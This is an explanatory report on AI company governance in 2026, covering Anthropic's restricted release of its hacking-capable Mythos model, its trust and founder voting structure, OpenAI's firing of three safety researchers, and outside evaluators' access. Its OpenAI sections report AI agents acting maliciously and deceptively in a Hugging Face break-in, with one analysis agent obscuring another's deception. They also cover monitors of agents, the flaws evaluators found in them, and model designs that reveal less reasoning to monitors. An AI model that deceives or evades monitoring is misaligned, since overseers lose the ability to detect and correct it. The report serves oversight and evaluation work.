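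The public record is too incomplete to measure the overall benefit. VulnCheck, a security firm that reviewed Anthropic's list of findings after five months, considered AI tools very useful for discovering flaws. But it found that the published data covered only a small fraction of the findings and contained many discrepancies. Keeping unpatched flaws secret is reasonable, but it does not explain the discrepancies.

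### Who was left out

The launch partners were mostly large, rich companies, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. A small security firm competing with CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks did not have the same tool. In Anthropic's defence, an attack on one of these companies could affect very many people, so protecting the companies first also protects their customers. The donations, the Linux Foundation's membership and the June expansion partly address the complaint. Participants could use Mythos Preview only for security, so they did not gain a general advantage over competitors.

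Excluding independent researchers is harder to justify. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. It had admitted about 200 organisations, at most one for every thousand in that estimate. Willison, an independent developer who was not among the trusted partners, nevertheless thought the risks credible and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". His view makes sense for a delay of months. The longer the restriction lasts, the more harm it does by excluding people who might have found flaws that the partners missed.

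Sceptics also suspected that withholding the model was marketing, as they had with GPT-2. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, accepted the comparison but thought the reasons differed, because OpenAI had feared vague harms while Anthropic could point to working exploits. Wiblin (2026), in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, argued that withholding the model was costing Anthropic billions in revenue. That figure may be too high, because the company also lacked computing capacity. When it launched Fable 5, it planned to remove that model from standard subscriptions after two weeks unless it had enough capacity to keep it there. AISI's outside tests are better evidence against the sceptics' suspicion, since AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models, though it also found limits.

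Restricting the model also concentrated power. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper's observation that a private company now held exploits for almost every well-known software project. The article added that thieves had much more reason to steal Anthropic's weights. Each repaired flaw makes the collection less dangerous, but repairs are slow, so much of it stays useful for months. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run large security projects like this one.

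In October Anthropic widened access for outsiders. Its Cyber Verification Program now has three tiers, and security professionals can apply for the one that suits their work, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies. The programme covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, which is sensible because the distinction between them has become less clear. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6 per cent on a hacking test, above Mythos 5.1 at 61.7 per cent. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent and costs less than a third of what Mythos Preview did.

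## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and founder control

Anthropic's leaders chose to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, although no written rule required it. They answer to a board of directors. Most of the board is elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with no financial stake in the company. The trustees can therefore change who supervises the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but they cannot give him orders. Anthropic's seven founders have controlled nearly all other shareholder votes since the company went public in November 2026.

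### How the trust works

In an ordinary company, only the stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors weigh other people's interests, but does not make them accountable to those people. In 2023, Anthropic presented the trust as a remedy for this lack of accountability. The trustees could, for example, ensure that executives had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy.

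Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped draft the arrangement for Anthropic, compare this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* to how hospital boards fill their seats. They add that trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, about new appointments. Amodei therefore has a say in who joins the body that oversees his board, but he cannot block anyone.

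Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three others: Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. The fifth seat was empty. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. None of the current four is known mainly for work on AI safety, and the blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looked more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The trustees can ask experts for help, but they are less well placed than Christiano was to notice a weak safety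 test.

The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The share has no expiry date, no claim on profits and no vote on other general matters. Anthropic phased this power in, starting with one director out of five, and promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board.

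### What the founders and the public can vote on

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9 per cent of general votes, divided among all holders | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
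| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of general votes | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

General votes include electing the directors whom the trust does not choose, so the trust and the founders can together fill the whole board. Anthropic warned in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

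The founders' share of the vote is much larger than their share of the company. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, they held about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them in September. That is roughly a tenth of the company, judging by Lichtenberg's figure that 846.8 million shares made up about 5 per cent. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holding, but neither this nor issuing more shares to the public would reduce the founders' 50.1 per cent of the vote.

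Amodei and the other six founders each have one vote on how to use the Class F share, so he normally needs three of them to agree with him. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders favour a proposal by 70 to 30, the Class F votes also divide 70 to 30 and the proposal passes. Public investors can then decide a general vote, but the founders have worked together for years and will probably avoid deadlock on anything important.

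The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve this new arrangement. In a draft quoted by The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Public investors accepted the terms too, buying 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each in the offering that closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

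If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, a process begins that eventually cancels the Class F share and ends the founders' control. The trust would keep its majority of board seats, and Class A holders would elect the other directors. Anthropic expects to then divide the board into three groups serving three-year terms, which would make it harder for new shareholders to replace directors quickly.

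The trust's hold over the board has a side effect that favours management: it makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so its nominating committee doesn't have to be independent. According to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026), Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She is the company's president, a founder and the chief executive's sister.

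According to the same report, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic set up this committee itself, whereas two states insisted that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee have its power to halt releases. Anthropic's trustees can influence their company's committee only through the directors they elect.

### If the trustees opposed a release

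Suppose Amodei wants to release a model in two weeks, but the trustees think its safeguards are too weak. Suppose the trust elected four of the board's seven members.

The trustees would probably know about the plan, because Anthropic's safety policy, at least in the version described earlier, required the chief executive to tell them before going ahead. They could also ask for the test results. Morley and colleagues describe a broad right to any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense, but neither reason would normally cover a summary of safety tests.

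The trustees could then advise Amodei to wait, but they have no veto over a model, and he could decline. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies them authority over strategy and day-to-day management.

Next, the trustees could take their case to the four directors they had elected, who make up a majority of the board and could vote to stop the release. But those directors have their own legal duties and do not take orders from the trust. If they think the safeguards are good enough, they can side with Amodei.

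As a last resort, the trustees could replace those directors, since they can change most of the board. A new majority could halt the release or dismiss Amodei, because the board chooses the chief executive. The trustees cannot dismiss him directly. In December 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no direct power to do so in the 2026 prospectus either.

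The trustees would struggle to replace directors quickly. Neither Anthropic's 2023 announcement nor the drafting lawyers' account gives a timetable for doing so. If the other three directors supported Amodei, the trustees would need all four of their seats to outvote them. They would have to find up to four qualified people willing to join the board during a fight with management, which could easily take longer than two weeks.

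If the trustees won only after a model was released, the new board could still withdraw it as long as the company hosted it. The trustees could do much less about internal deployment. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review, which is too little time to replace a board.

Management would also have ways to resist. Employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did when its directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The company, or a group of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, could sue the trustees to enforce the trust's terms. Morley and colleagues mention no similar right for the public. Those who can sue are therefore more likely to complain that the trustees were too strict than that they were too lenient.

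Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients in 2023 that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a repeat. The trust elected only one director at the time, so Israel's claim was stronger then than it would be now. The trustees can now elect a board majority willing to dismiss the chief executive, but they would face the same question as OpenAI's directors about whether the staff would accept the dismissal.

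### What the trustees have done so far

The trust's clearest achievements are its board appointments. Besides Narasimhan, it appointed Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix who is now the lead independent director. Their experience as executives may make them harder for a chief executive to mislead. But their backgrounds are in business, so like OpenAI's directors, they depend on technical staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

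The trustees also have an advisory role. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said it expected trustees to advise top management on critical decisions, including those about AI's risks and effects on society, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*. For example, the *Financial Times* reported that trustees encouraged Anthropic to limit the rollout of Mythos.

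It is hard to tell how much that advice mattered. Anthropic's leaders already had their own researchers' findings about the model's hacking ability and may have wanted to restrict it anyway. The trustees may have strengthened the leaders' resolve or suggested better terms, and such encouragement is most useful when executives are undecided. But the example does not show that the trustees could have got the same result if Amodei had been set on a general release, which is when a veto would matter.

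The trustees' power to replace most of the directors could still give executives more reason to listen to their advice, even if the trustees never threaten to use it. This influence leaves little public evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether management respects the trustees or the trustees rarely disagree with management.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and included a way to undo it. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained control of more board seats. The trustees could also agree on changes with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust could elect a majority of the board. That limit was sensible, because trustees who chose most of the directors could otherwise have rewritten the terms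 with their own appointees.

Critics argued early on that the trust could be left powerless because a supermajority of shareholders could override it. Anthropic's 2023 announcement did not give the size of the supermajority, and Amazon and Google were becoming large shareholders. If a few investors could reach the threshold together, the trustees would keep their power only as long as those investors allowed it. Critics also doubted whether the trust would get its majority on the board.

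In 2026, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, revisited the debate over the trust and asked whether it now elected a majority of the board, as Anthropic had promised it would by September 2027. His answer was "Kinda". Anthropic had announced, more than a year before the deadline, that trust-appointed directors were a majority. It was less clear who could take that majority away.

Fried and Reiter (2026), two legal scholars at Harvard, considered the ability to overrule the trust an advantage. Their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, compared Anthropic with OpenAI. Both companies raise money from investors who want profits but let people those investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up for the mission. Fried and Reiter call these people "self-appointed mission guardians" and found only one earlier example, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's when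 Unilever owned it. Ben & Jerry's had an independent board that was supposed to protect the brand's social mission, and the board ended up suing Unilever.

Investors face the risk that guardians nobody can remove will misjudge the mission or sacrifice a great deal of money for a small benefit. Fried and Reiter describe the resulting tension as potentially unmanageable. Fortune (2026) reported that they thought Anthropic had the better of the two models because a supermajority of its investors could end the trust's control, though they did not think this had resolved the underlying conflict. This power might also help the mission indirectly, since investors may be more willing to fund a company with trustees if they know they can stop a reckless trustee.

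The objection is that investors are most likely to use an override when safety is most expensive. Suppose the directors chosen by the trustees delay a product by a month, at a cost of $1 billion. Most investors would probably complain but leave the trust alone. If the directors instead refused to release any new model for a year, while competitors took Anthropic's customers, investors would have a strong reason to unite against them. The trust would then protect cheap precautions but might fail to protect costly ones like a year's halt, which is the sort of decision the company created it for.

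Fried and Reiter could reply that guardians are not necessarily stronger when owners cannot override them. OpenAI's investors had no formal way to remove the directors who dismissed Altman, yet most of those directors were gone within five days. A supermajority vote would at least require many owners to agree and give the trustees time to explain themselves. This reply is persuasive if the threshold is high and the shares are widely held, but much weaker if a small group can reach the threshold over a weekend.

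The public listing changed the balance of power that Fried and Reiter described in May. Amazon and Google now hold mainly Class N shares, which normally carry no vote, so the early fear that they would join forces against the trust is now less plausible. Ordinary investors cannot outvote the founders in a general vote. As thezvi reads the prospectus, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Employees vote through their Class E shares, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how much of their Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity.

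For safety, an override held by founders and employees has one advantage over an override held by outside investors. The founders have pledged most of their wealth to charity and may accept losses that a pension fund would not, and employees who have pledged the most stock have less of their own money at stake in a vote. The disadvantage is that the trust exists partly to check Anthropic's leaders. The founders include the chief executive and the president, and the employees work for them. Investors could once have used the override to protect their money, but it may now protect management from the trust's oversight.

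Whether Amodei could use the Class F share against the trust depends on how united the founders are. If several of them agreed with the trustees that a model was dangerous, he might not have the votes. If they all backed him, the trustees would need the employees on their side.

### A policy that Anthropic could rewrite

Anthropic's mission, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, is written into its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic makes much more specific promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but that is an ordinary company policy, which it can change much more easily than the certificate.

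In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers could take the lead. Anthropic's mission did not prevent the change, because directors could believe in good faith that humanity was better off with Anthropic at the frontier. A critic could cite the same mission to argue for keeping the commitment. Because the mission's wording supports either decision, it gives a court or trustee little basis for overruling the board.

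Trust-appointed directors were not a majority of the board in February, so the trustees could have objected to the revision but could not have formed a board majority to reverse it until April at the earliest. They have had that option since then, so their attitude to the policy now better indicates what they will accept.

Anthropic's argument about competitors has some merit. If one developer stops and three others continue, the others remain dangerous and the first loses influence over them. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and a commitment to pause is valuable mainly because it applies when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. By October, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic was willing to admit outside evaluators even if other companies did not, but wanted any broader slowdown to cover the whole industry. A trustee who wanted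 the company to stop alone would therefore have to challenge its declared strategy, a much bigger step than advising it to give a new model to fewer customers.

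## OpenAI's dismissed researchers and access for outside evaluators

The directors and trustees who oversee AI companies rely on safety staff to tell them when a model is dangerous. Outside evaluators also rely on safety staff, who know which tests went badly and where the records are. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and the researchers said they had been doing their jobs. At the time, OpenAI was negotiating terms for embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside an AI company to assess its models and safety practices.

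### The 2024 letter on confidentiality agreements

OpenAI's staff had argued with the company about secrecy before. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and an independent body. They also wanted protection for people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They argued that whistleblower laws did little to help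 them because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and many AI risks involve nothing illegal.

The signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets but did not explain what an employee should do when the secret is part of the danger, such as a design that makes a model harder to monitor. That problem was central to the dispute in 2026.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

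OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. The company agreed to let METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed its gpt-oss tests, help investigate.

People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to prevent outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation carried by Hindustan Times. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, said he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and named Korbak to the team working with METR. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, who had publicly called for an investigation.

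Greenblatt and two METR employees did the work. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They could examine only one week of activity in July, although the trouble had begun in May. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

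The three investigators could not read so much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. OpenAI covered the cost of about $400,000. The investigators acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers, and Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, the agent doing the analysis did not make clear that another agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

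Even so, the public learned much more than it would have from OpenAI alone. The investigators showed how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. Their report helped prompt Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, to resign with a public warning. The investigators called their inquiry "brief", and many safety researchers cited it as a reason to give evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

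### The proposal to preserve monitorability

OpenAI's researchers could investigate the agents' plans because the company's models write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI introduced such models in late 2024, chiefly because reasoning in writing made them better at mathematics and coding, but it also made them easier to monitor. A second AI model can raise an alarm if it reads that an agent intends to steal a password, whereas it would see only the theft if the agent did its planning in internal computations.

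Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve this ability. Its co-authors included Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. By summer 2026, people at AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it on OpenAI's internal Slack, in a channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

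In August Balesni and several colleagues wrote a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

The proposal called for an agreement between companies because a company that gave up such designs alone might fall behind one that used them. But negotiators have to tell outsiders something about the designs they want to rule out, and those designs are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Removing the technical details helps but doesn't fully protect the secret, because a competitor may guess that a particular kind of design works if a company's safety staff suddenly start worrying about it.

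On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but said he too wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody could monitor.

### The investigation and the dismissals

Within weeks, OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those messages to delete automatically. A week later, around the start of October, OpenAI called all three to meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

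Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, without saying which messages it meant or putting anything in writing. Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She previously had permission to use the inbox for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove her access nearly a year earlier, but it had not done so. Her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake, and she says she told the executive within minutes and did not share the contents.

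Korbak, Wang and Balesni defended their conduct and made three recommendations in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express reproduced in full.

| Matter | The researchers' letter | OpenAI's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | They acted within their jobs and the norms of the time | They broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" |
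| The rules | OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face inquiry | The policies were clear, and OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes |
| The evidence | They did not leak to The Information, and OpenAI never asked them about a rumoured board memo | The breach of trust went beyond what the letter describes |
| Speaking up | Former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns | The dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns |
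| Outside evaluators | OpenAI must give them ongoing, employee-like access, as Altman promised | OpenAI is finalising contracts and remains committed to embedding assessors |
| Monitorability | No frontier company should pursue developments that reduce it further | Preserving it requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI |

OpenAI's statement makes its agreement with the researchers sound broader than it was. The company promised to embed evaluators but did not repeat the phrase "employee-like access". It also agreed that the industry should make a commitment on monitorability, but did not promise to avoid less monitorable designs in the meantime.

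### What remains unknown

OpenAI suspected the three of giving secrets about its models' designs to Greenblatt, and according to Balesni it suspected Greenblatt of leaking to the press. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters. OpenAI has not made its evidence public. The researchers argued that they had no reason to leak, because the article damaged their work on an agreement between companies. This is plausible, since a report that OpenAI had adopted such a technique could encourage competitors to do the same. But someone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI into changing course might still have seen a reason to leak.

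Korbak called self-deleting messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they do protect conversations if somebody steals a phone. But a company that lets its staff discuss a sensitive investigation with outsiders has good reason to want a record of what they said. OpenAI had not approved Signal for this work, although its spokeswoman said using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak and Greenblatt also communicated on OpenAI's Slack, which the company could inspect.

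OpenAI's explanation of Wang's dismissal is the hardest to follow. Wang says the company told her she was dismissed for her access to the inbox, but its spokeswoman said it had no problem with that access. OpenAI may have objected to something she did with the information, but it hasn't said what. It told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

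The two sides also disagree about whether clear rules existed. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the rules that applied in August. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI, among other things, to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. One of the company's research leaders "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations in an internal memo. Someone can support clearer rules and still think the old ones were clear enough to enforce, but OpenAI should explain which old rule each researcher broke.

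None of this proves that OpenAI punished the three for their opinions. The company had put Korbak on the team working with METR, and its senior staff had discussed Balesni's proposal with him. But the dismissals can discourage other employees even if they were justified. An employee who does not know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may avoid evaluators altogether. The Safety and Security Committee could reduce that fear by reading the investigators' file and telling staff whether the evidence supported the decision, without releasing the details.

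### The terms of access

OpenAI had run a separate pilot over the summer, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses. According to the article, OpenAI says it has since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

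Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what evaluators could publish. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. The table covers the summer pilot, Anthropic's agreement, and the two November agreements with the most detailed public terms.

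| Term | OpenAI with METR and Redwood | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research | OpenAI with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | 21 July to 11 August | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Systems | Internal code and documentation | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
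| Staff contact | Some technical staff, with an escort on site | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Approved researchers |
| Publication | A broad summary | No prior approval needed | Two reports | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |

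The financial terms are less clear. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that neither the organisation nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover computing, equipment and workspace. Reuters' reports on the summer pilot and on Anthropic's agreement do not mention a fee. METR has other sources of money. It reported in August that it had raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months.

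Under a November agreement with OpenAI, METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. METR will use versions of the model saved during the run, records of the model's attempts and the monitors' logs, and can set its own priorities within the run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on agreement about its scope.

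Goodfire will study models' internal computations during training and help OpenAI's researchers correct unwanted behaviour. It will publish some of what it learns, but will report mainly to those researchers. The blogger Zvi thought this looked like contract work. Such work may well make models safer, but it cannot replace an independent report to the public.

Anthropic plans three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will not need permission but will have less access than METR. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

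One of the largest differences between the two companies is in evaluators' contact with staff. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, employees who are not on the approved list can approach the evaluators, but OpenAI must be involved before a substantive conversation.

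Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that nobody switched on the monitors for a training run, Apollo would need the logs or a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing that. If OpenAI refused to give a statement, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its findings.

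The rule has some justification because employees can be wrong or repeat gossip, as Ilya Sutskever did when he told OpenAI's directors an unchecked story about GPT-4 Turbo in 2023. But evaluators need informal conversations to learn which records to request. An approved list makes those conversations less likely, especially after OpenAI has dismissed people over their contacts with outsiders.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

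On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Two days later, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he described the company only as "excited by ideas like independent auditors".

OpenAI's November agreements do not fulfil the pledge. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The dismissed researchers had called for ongoing access in their letter, but the agreements with Apollo Research and Transluce have fixed terms.

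Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She told NPR that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI's announcement describes discussions with the relevant researchers and engineers more generally, so the number may be higher. But she was right that a normal employee does not need the company's approval to discuss work with a colleague.

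Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary given Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. If he is right, access was already falling short of that commitment before the dismissals, so they cannot be the original cause of the shortfall.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with assessors, said the company was giving them access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These are reasonable arguments for starting with pilots, and Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors for that reason. But they don't explain why Anthropic could offer METR much wider access a month earlier, when there were no established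 standards either.

The narrow assignments may still produce important results. The Hugging Face trouble began with models in training, so OpenAI's largest training run is a good place to look for more trouble. Apollo Research will investigate whether training rewarded models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it.

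Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include access to more models and to information on how test results influence release decisions. Altman could still keep his promise then. For now, Transluce will report publicly which requests for further access OpenAI approved and which it declined, so readers can judge how willing the company was to grant access.

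### Trade secrets

AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to a competitor. A few sentences about a new design might save a rival months of work. In the summer pilot, the evaluators used devices that stayed on OpenAI's premises, which made it harder to copy files but could not stop them from remembering ideas. OpenAI's newer protocols also include cooling-off periods and disclosures of conflicts of interest.

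The evaluator METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved can see details of unreleased models, and they refer to the models by code names. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

The trade-secret argument is strongest for model architecture, the design of a model's neural network. Anthropic doesn't share architecture with METR because it considers the risk of leaks high. But architecture also affects how much of its reasoning a model writes down. METR can test whether a monitor catches bad behaviour in a finished model, but without knowing the architecture, it would have more difficulty warning that the next model will be harder to monitor. Balesni's proposal addressed this problem, so even the most generous agreement leaves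 out something the dismissed researchers considered essential.

The argument is much weaker for test results and safety procedures. An evaluator can report that a monitor missed one dangerous action in five without explaining how the company built the model. A competitor also learns little from hearing that a company broke its own rules.

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce contains a useful compromise. The Safety and Security Committee receives the complete report, including passages OpenAI removes from the public version. Transluce can also raise disputes over access with OpenAI's executives and the committee, and can go to the committee directly if that fails. The committee's part-time directors will so get some evidence from people outside OpenAI. In the summer pilot, OpenAI received the full 61-page report, and the public received only a summary that did not reveal what OpenAI had removed.

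### Small teams and commercial ties

Six people cannot examine everything a frontier company does. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days each, a total of at most 18 working days. The summer pilot amounted to about 30 working days. Apollo Research's six people could contribute roughly 500 over four months if they all work full time.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with the inspectors whom regulators place permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thought the arrangement compared poorly, since banks have larger teams, rotating staff and decades of experience with inspection. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he warned that METR would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, of Black Hills Information Security, was much more enthusiastic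 and hoped that other companies would copy the arrangement.

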